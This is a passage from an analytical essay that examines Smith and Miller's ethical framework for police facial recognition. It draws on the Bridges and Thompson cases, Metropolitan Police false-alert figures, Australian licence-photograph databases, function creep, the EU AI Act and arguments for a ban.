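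Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on him negligible and said it carried no more weight because others were similarly affected. Holgate and Farbey describe this as a matter of "judgment not multiplication". Smith and Miller, by contrast, give weight to citizens' combined privacy. The court has a point that many trivial intrusions need not add up to a grave one. But some of the harm appears only when many people are scanned, because a state that can find anyone in a crowd has a power over its citizens that it would not gain by scanning one man.

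In both their article and their book, Smith and Miller say that South Wales Police "arguably" had a morally acceptable aim, which was to match passers-by with people suspected of serious crimes such as terrorism. The appeal ruling, which only the book mentions, casts doubt on that description because the force's watch list criteria were far wider.

### From CCTV to watch lists

Smith and Miller begin with CCTV in a public place, where only the police can see the images and may use them only to identify people who committed crimes there. They think this use can override the right not to be photographed. They add that the police may "presumably" also use the footage to identify someone who is on a watch list for a serious crime committed elsewhere. If so, it seems acceptable to them for software to do the matching.

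The first step was acceptable on the condition that police would use the footage only for crimes in the area, and the second drops that condition. In the third, a live system computes a template for every passer-by and checks it against the list, whereas with ordinary CCTV, officers look through the footage after a crime and most people on it never attract attention. Live checking is hard to reconcile with Smith and Miller's own principle that people should be free from criminal investigation or unreasonable monitoring without prior evidence against them.

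One can defend the step by comparing the camera to an officer who stands on a corner with photographs of ten wanted men. She looks at everyone to find a few, and nobody thinks she is investigating the whole street. The comparison is fair as long as the system deletes the other faces, just as she forgets them. The Court of Appeal called the automatic and almost immediate deletion of unmatched data "crucial", and Smith and Miller's argument should include it as a condition. Their argument should also limit the length of the list, since no officer could look for 10,000 people at once.

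### False alerts and racial bias

Smith and Miller can also be criticised for saying little about mistakes. They list causes of error, such as poor light and ageing, and require facial recognition to be effective. But they do not discuss how often live systems point police to the wrong person, or whether these errors affect some racial groups more often.

Even a system with a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people it scans are on the watch list. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are on the list, and correctly identifies nine of those ten. The number of false alerts depends on how often it wrongly matches one of the other 99,990 people to someone on the list.

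| False alerts per innocent face | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 9 | about 2 | about 82% |

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If only one did, the better system would still raise about two false alerts, and on average fewer than a third of its alerts would be correct.

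The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has had a larger share of correct alerts than in either row of the table. According to Holgate and Farbey, its cameras raised one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and 10 September 2024, and 2.1 per cent of alerts were false. These figures imply about 140 correct alerts per 100,000 faces, many more than in the example. That is why the share of correct alerts was so high, even though false alerts were more common than in the table's second row. The force raised its matching threshold that July. None of its 453 alerts from 11 September to the end of the year was false, and it recorded 12 false alerts from January to 10 October 2025.

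One of the earlier mistakes led to a court case. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, as his brother. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He eventually proved who he was with a picture of his passport. The police later paid him a settlement.

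The main evidence on race is a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. A police witness told the court that the test found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender, and nobody challenged her account. In the same test, at the threshold then in use, the software falsely matched one person in 60,000 when the watch list held 1,000 people, but one in 6,000 when it held 10,000.

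If police place their cameras mostly in areas where many Black people live, as Thompson fears, Black people will experience more false alerts even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Twelve false alerts are also too few to show whether errors are evenly distributed in practice. In Smith and Miller's framework, false alerts make a system less effective and more intrusive, and so harder to justify. An uneven burden also weakens the free-rider argument, because Smith and Miller accept that people who bear greater burdens may have grounds to refuse.

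### British police use in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police began a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street furniture. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and that police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The police also reported that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, but without a comparison with similar areas, it is unclear whether the cameras caused the fall.

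Police on London's railways had much less success. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that they spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. Although the software rarely made a mistake, the trial would fail Smith and Miller's requirement of effectiveness because police scanned half a million people for no clear benefit. Croydon comes much closer to meeting it, although some of the 173 arrests may have been for offences that Smith and Miller would consider too minor.

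Correct alerts can also lead police to stop people who are doing nothing wrong. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration requirements. The other 79 stops cannot be justified as catching someone wanted for a crime. They have to be justified by the risk that these offenders pose, and supporters can say that checking on such offenders protects the public.

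The Metropolitan Police plans to install dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of 2026. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reports that the cameras will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At the early 2024 error rate, 300,000 scans would produce about nine false alerts daily. The civil liberties group Liberty wants the force to pause until a law is in place.

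### British law in 2026

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. They argued that it still gave officers too much discretion, the fault that the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales. The High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026.

The policy allows live facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the police district. Holgate and Farbey held that these rules, together with the limits on watch lists and the need for authorisation, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

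Clear rules can still be broad. The policy ranks areas within each district, so even the safest district has hotspots. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges excluded the claimants' expert evidence on how much of London the policy covered because it did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. Hotspot watch lists may include people suspected of theft, drug offences or criminal damage. A suspected shoplifter could therefore be on one, which conflicts with Smith and Miller's example but not with their three-year rule.

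The policy's test of proportionality closely resembles Smith and Miller's. The authorising officer must ask whether a deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefits fairly balance the interference with people's rights. Under the policy, a deployment is also harder to justify the more people it affects, which is closer to Smith and Miller's view than to the Court of Appeal's. But the police apply the test themselves, and the claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the policy or any deployment was proportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concludes that the narrow framing of the claim left significant questions unanswered.

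Parliament may answer some of those questions. After a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, the government announced in November that it would introduce a statutory framework. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) sets out plans for specific powers and duties for users of the technology, and for an independent oversight body. That body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and the law would require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government would introduce the rules through the Police Reform Bill and that they would apply in England and Wales.

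The Home Office says police use would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers must believe wanted people could be in the area. That will nearly always be true in central London. The announcement mentions no minimum seriousness for the offences, so much will depend on whether the bill or the later code of practice sets one.

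## Function creep and the safeguards Smith and Miller propose

### How data and powers spread

Function creep occurs when data or powers justified for one purpose come to be used for others. Smith and Miller describe three processes behind it. Agencies reuse data, as when police search photographs that people supplied for a driver's licence. Governments extend emergency powers from terrorism to serious crime and eventually to crime in general. Agencies also link databases, and the combined records reveal more than each did alone. In the book, they give the example of Palantir, an American company whose software lets police connect a person to photographs, phone numbers, cars and social media accounts.

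Linking data can be intrusive even when the purpose stays the same. A detective who combines camera footage with phone records is still investigating the same murder, but may also learn about a suspect's affair or visits to a clinic.

Smith and Miller's main example of function creep is phone metadata, which records who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A 2015 Australian law requires phone companies to keep this data for two years. Agencies can obtain it without a warrant, even to enforce laws whose only penalty is a fine. Politicians justified the law by citing the threat of terrorism, but Smith and Miller report that terrorism accounts for a small proportion of the investigations that use metadata. Parliament had limited the scheme to a short list of agencies, but local councils and other bodies obtained metadata through an older telecommunications law. In 2020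 a parliamentary committee recommended ending access through the older law.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided more examples. Israel's security agency, Shin Bet, reportedly used a database of citizens' metadata to trace infections. China's Health Code app, which had more than 700 million users, gave each person a colour that determined where they could go, and shared their location with the police. Smith and Miller noted signs that the app would outlast the pandemic. In 2021 police in Western Australia used data from a venue check-in app in a murder investigation, and the state government then passed a law to stop the practice.

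The check-in case is awkward for Smith and Miller, who think a murder investigation can override privacy. At one point they object only to reusing data "without appropriate justification", and a murder investigation might qualify. But in discussing the pandemic, they say that data collected in an emergency must not be used for purposes beyond those intended when the law was enacted. The stricter rule seems right for check-in data. People cooperated because they believed the data was for tracing infections, and if police use it even once for something else, fewer people may cooperate in the next epidemic.

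### The privacy of the whole citizenry

Smith and Miller give weight to citizens' combined privacy because intrusions on a whole population can shift power from citizens to the state, even if each intrusion is small. A government that can search every driver's photograph can identify anyone at a demonstration, or any official who is filmed meeting a journalist. It does not need to know in advance who its critics will be, and citizens gain no matching ability to watch the government.

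In the last chapter of the book, Smith and Miller argue that some freedoms are joint. Nobody can hold a demonstration alone, and there is little point in voting freely if everyone else votes as a dictator instructs. Smith and Miller do not apply this point to cameras, but it is another reason for concern about them. If cameras deter half the people who would have joined a march, those who still go also lose something, even if they do not mind the cameras. A court that considers only how much a scan harms the person scanned, as the Court of Appeal did in *Bridges*, will miss this loss.

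One can reply that states already hold tax records and command armies, and that officials can have a power without abusing it. This shows that a dangerous power can be worth having if institutions control it, and Smith and Miller agree. Their argument also depends on how many people surveillance deters, but they offer no evidence about that. The number presumably varies with how much people trust the police and the courts.

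### Australia's licence photographs

In Australia, police gained access to licence photographs without a vote in parliament. In 2009 New South Wales changed its licensing regulations so that facial recognition software could search the photographs. In 2015 it changed them again to let the state police, the federal police and the domestic intelligence agency obtain the photographs without a warrant when investigating terrorism or "relevant criminal activity".

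The federal government announced a national system the same year, and at first tried to create it by regulation too. In October 2017 the federal and state governments agreed to share identity information. According to a report from the Parliament of Australia, the agreed purposes included law enforcement, national security, road safety and service delivery. After being criticised for trying to avoid parliament, the government introduced legislation that would also have let businesses check their customers' identities. The committee examining the 2019 bills, which later failed, questioned who could use the system, whether users would need warrants and how serious an offence had to be to justify its use.

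Some of the services operated anyway. iTnews' *Gov to scale back one-to-many face matching by law enforcement* describes one that let police submit an image of a face and see up to 20 possible matches.

In December 2023 parliament passed a much narrower law, the *Identity Verification Services Act 2023*. It lets organisations verify that a person matches the photograph on their own document. It allows one-to-many searches, which identify a person from their face, only to protect people such as undercover officers and witnesses with new identities. Police might check whether a search on an undercover officer's face would reveal her real name. Information Age's *Govt ploughs ahead with facial recognition system* quotes Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, as saying that the services could not conduct one-to-many matching for law enforcement or intelligence gathering. The Act also requires states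 to take reasonable steps to tell drivers that their details are in the database, and requires the Information Commissioner to assess the system every year.

States are still joining the national driver licence database. Western Australian drivers can now verify their licence photographs in the government's identity app, according to myID's *Rolling out photo verification using drivers licence*. South Australia expects to start checks in late 2026. Service SA's *National Driver Licence Facial Recognition Solution* explains that drivers there cannot opt out of the database, but an organisation needs their express consent for each check and receives only a yes or no. Drivers therefore do not give strong consent to being included, though they could give it for an individual check. McConvey (2026), in *NSW opens driver photo database to Commonwealth face matching*, reports that reforms aimed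 at organised crime allow New South Wales to take part and also widen police access to toll camera images.

The 2023 Act restricts only the national services, so a state can still search its own photographs. In September 2025, New South Wales, the most populous state, invited bids for software to do this. One purpose of the software is to help police identify persons of interest, according to Biometric Update's *Australian state seeks facial recognition supplier for driver's license system*. The Act therefore protects drivers from a national police search, but drivers in New South Wales remain exposed to the kind of search that the 2015 regulation permitted.

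### Can police build a database from licence photographs?

In the book's chapter on faces, Smith and Miller make three statements that are hard to combine:

1. Licence and passport images arguably ought to be available for wider police purposes, such as tracking people suspected of serious crimes.
2. A national face database for serious crimes may be acceptable if it is subject to proper accountability.
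3. Creating national databases for law enforcement and security from licence or passport images is morally unacceptable function creep.

The article includes the first two statements. In the book, Smith and Miller kept the other statements and added the condemnation of such databases.

On one reading, police who suspect a particular man could obtain his licence photograph, but could not compare an unknown person's face with everyone's licence photographs. The acceptable national database would then contain only photographs from other sources, such as those of convicted offenders. All three statements can be true on this reading, but detectives with a CCTV still of an unknown murderer could not search licence photographs, and such searches are the main reason for wanting a national system.

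On another reading, the condemnation covers only databases with broad purposes and no public approval. This fits the next sentences, where Smith and Miller demand specific purposes, public debate and legislation. A database restricted by statute to serious crimes would then be acceptable, even if it used licence photographs. But Smith and Miller condemn the creation of such databases without an exception for good legislation, and they single out universal databases as especially bad. Licence and passport photographs cover most adults, so a serious-crime database built from them would be close to universal.

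Leaving the photographs with each state would not help if police could search them all through a central hub. Police would have the same power to find people as they would with a national database, even though technically nobody would have created one.

The reading based on purpose and approval fits the rest of the chapter best, but Smith and Miller would have to qualify their condemnation to adopt it. They would also have to explain why a near-universal search is proportionate for serious crimes when they think a low-level terrorist threat might not justify a database of all citizens.

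### Dual-use dilemmas and the example of China

Smith and Miller describe facial recognition as a dual-use technology, a term they take from debates about nuclear science and research on dangerous viruses. They define such a technology as one that can bring great benefits but can also be used by someone who aims to cause large-scale harm, with or without weapons. The definition excludes a baseball bat, because the harm it can do is too small. It also excludes unforeseeable accidents, but it can include a disaster caused by gross negligence if the original researchers could have predicted it.

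Smith and Miller use "dilemma" loosely to mean a choice in which every option has a significant moral drawback, even though one may be clearly better than the others. If police reject facial recognition, some crimes go unsolved, and if they adopt it, citizens may lose autonomy. Smith and Miller add that identifying someone is not necessarily harmful in itself, but it enables harmful actions such as wrongful arrest. They think careful design of the technology and the institutions around it can remove much of the danger and keep most of the benefit.

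In a typical dual-use case, well-meaning researchers develop something that a malevolent person later exploits, as when an authoritarian government acquires face-matching software. New South Wales was different. Ordinary police forces with ordinary aims obtained a little more access each time, so keeping the technology away from bad actors would have made no difference there.

China is Smith and Miller's main example of malevolent use. They describe cities that used facial recognition to shame jaywalkers on public screens, and a social credit system that was moving towards giving every citizen a score that would determine access to loans, transport and schools. Later scholarship does not support this account of the credit system. In *Social Credit* (2023), Vincent Brussee describes a fragmented set of blacklists and local schemes, with much of the regulation aimed at businesses and no single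 national score for individuals. The best-known travel bans apply to people who have failed to obey court judgments, often over debts.

Smith and Miller's better example is Xinjiang, where the authorities use facial recognition to monitor the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. It shows what a state unrestrained by courts or elections can do with the technology. But they also call China the "potential endpoint" for democracies on their current course. To support that, they would need evidence that safeguards fail in countries that have them.

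### The proposed safeguards

Smith and Miller's recommendations are scattered across the article and the book. Each answers a different danger.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|
| Specific purpose | Vague aims that could justify almost any later use |
| Proof of effectiveness | Intrusion that brings little or no benefit |
| Legislation | Officials extending their own powers by regulation |
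| Public debate | Systems that citizens never had a chance to reject |
| Restricted access | Misuse by staff, or use by agencies with no good reason to search |
| Warrants | Police judging for themselves whether their suspicions justify a search |
| Judicial review | Unlawful use that police and ministers fail to correct |

In the last chapter, Smith and Miller also propose that citizens own their biometric data, that an independent public authority store it, and that security agencies need a warrant to see it. This would prevent a police force from quietly widening its own access. Australia has not gone this far. A government department hosts the licence database.

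A recent trial in Western Australia shows how easily police can neglect such safeguards. In June 2026 the state's police began scanning passers-by from a marked van. McConvey (2026), in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*, reports that they had not consulted the privacy commissioner. Burt (2026), in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*, reports that the privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates later called the consultation rushed and inadequate. By September the police had made 900,000 scans. McConvey (2026), in *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*, quotes their claim of a "tangible increase in community safety". Smith and Miller reject such general appeals and ask for evidence that a system achieves a specific purpose.

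### A warrant to scan a crowd

Smith and Miller say that using facial recognition to find a murderer or suspected terrorist is justified "if conducted under warrant", but they do not explain how a warrant would work for a live camera. A search warrant usually names a place or person, and a judge decides whether the police have good enough grounds, but no judge could find grounds for suspecting each of 900,000 people who pass a camera.

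A judge could instead approve each name on the watch list. This would prevent police from adding someone on a hunch, and the work involved would discourage very long lists. But it would protect only the people on the list. The camera would still scan everyone else, and police could place it outside a mosque or a union meeting.

To protect passers-by, the judge would also have to approve the deployment. Police would explain whom they wanted to find and why they expected to find them at that location, and the order would set the place and hours and require police to delete unmatched faces. This is closer to permission for a roadblock than to an ordinary search warrant, because the judge decides whether the purpose justifies stopping or scanning people who are not suspected of anything. The requirement would work well when police expect a fugitive at a particular station. Police could hardly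 meet it for a camera that runs every day to search for hundreds of people.

A warrant is simpler for ordinary CCTV. Smith and Miller suggest that police should see footage from crime hotspots only after a crime or when they need to track a suspect. A judge can assess either reason without considering everyone on the recording.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives legal force to several of these safeguards. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least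 four years. Because shoplifting is not on the list, the Act avoids the main problem with Smith and Miller's three-year rule.

A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and it may choose not to. A judge or independent authority must approve each use as necessary and proportionate, normally in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The approval must limit the time, the place and the people sought, which makes it a workable form of warrant for scanning a crowd. The Act is weaker on effectiveness, because police must assess the effect on people's rights but need not show that earlier deployments caught anyone.

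The Act is more lenient about searches of recorded images. Police looking for a particular suspect will have to seek approval within 48 hours, but they will not need approval for a first identification from evidence directly linked to a crime. They could therefore search for the unknown man in a murder scene photograph without the warrant that Smith and Miller require. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027.

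Other bans in the Act match concerns in the book. The Act forbids building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, as Clearview AI did, and predicting solely from someone's profile that they will commit a crime. It also forbids some forms of social scoring. However, it exempts systems used only for national security, the area from which Smith and Miller expect emergency powers to spread.

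### The case for a ban

Someone who favours a ban can agree that a search for a murderer under warrant would be justified, but object that the limits will not last. Once a government has paid for the cameras and the database, another use costs little. Police can point to a crime that a wider search would have solved, while the harm to everyone else is spread across many people and hard to see. Mark Andrejevic, an academic quoted in Biometric Update's *Australia's AG says biometric driver's licence verification system operational in weeks*, warns that widespread use could normalise surveillance. He thinks a national identity system is already forming in Australia as states combine licence and passport photographs.

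Hungary provides stronger evidence than China because it holds contested elections and belongs to the EU. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, having just made it possible to ban Pride marches. Attending a banned gathering was a minor offence, punishable by a fine. Smith and Miller say that police should not use face databases to identify protesters at a political rally. But in Hungary the threat came from legislation, which is one of their main safeguards. The EU's ban did not clearly apply, because police could compare the images after the event.

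Smith and Miller's best reply is that a parliament willing to remove a warrant requirement could also repeal a ban. They say that a slide into excessive surveillance is "far from inevitable" and that citizens can decide jointly which uses to allow. The history of Australia's national system supports them, since parliament refused the broad bills of 2019 and later passed a law that excluded ordinary police searches. A complete ban would also leave unsolved some murders that a restricted search might have solved. Smith and Miller do suggest banning companies from using facial recognition for profit.

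The reply is more convincing for searches of licence photographs than for live cameras. Governments will keep the photographs for road safety whether or not police can search them, so a ban would leave most of the infrastructure in place. A ban on live facial recognition could prevent a network of face-matching cameras from being built, and a later government that wanted one would have to argue for it publicly and pay for it. Legislators who reject a ban could still have permission for live cameras expire after a few years unless parliament renews it. Smith and Miller do not propose this, but it would serve their aim of putting the burden of proof on those who say the system works.
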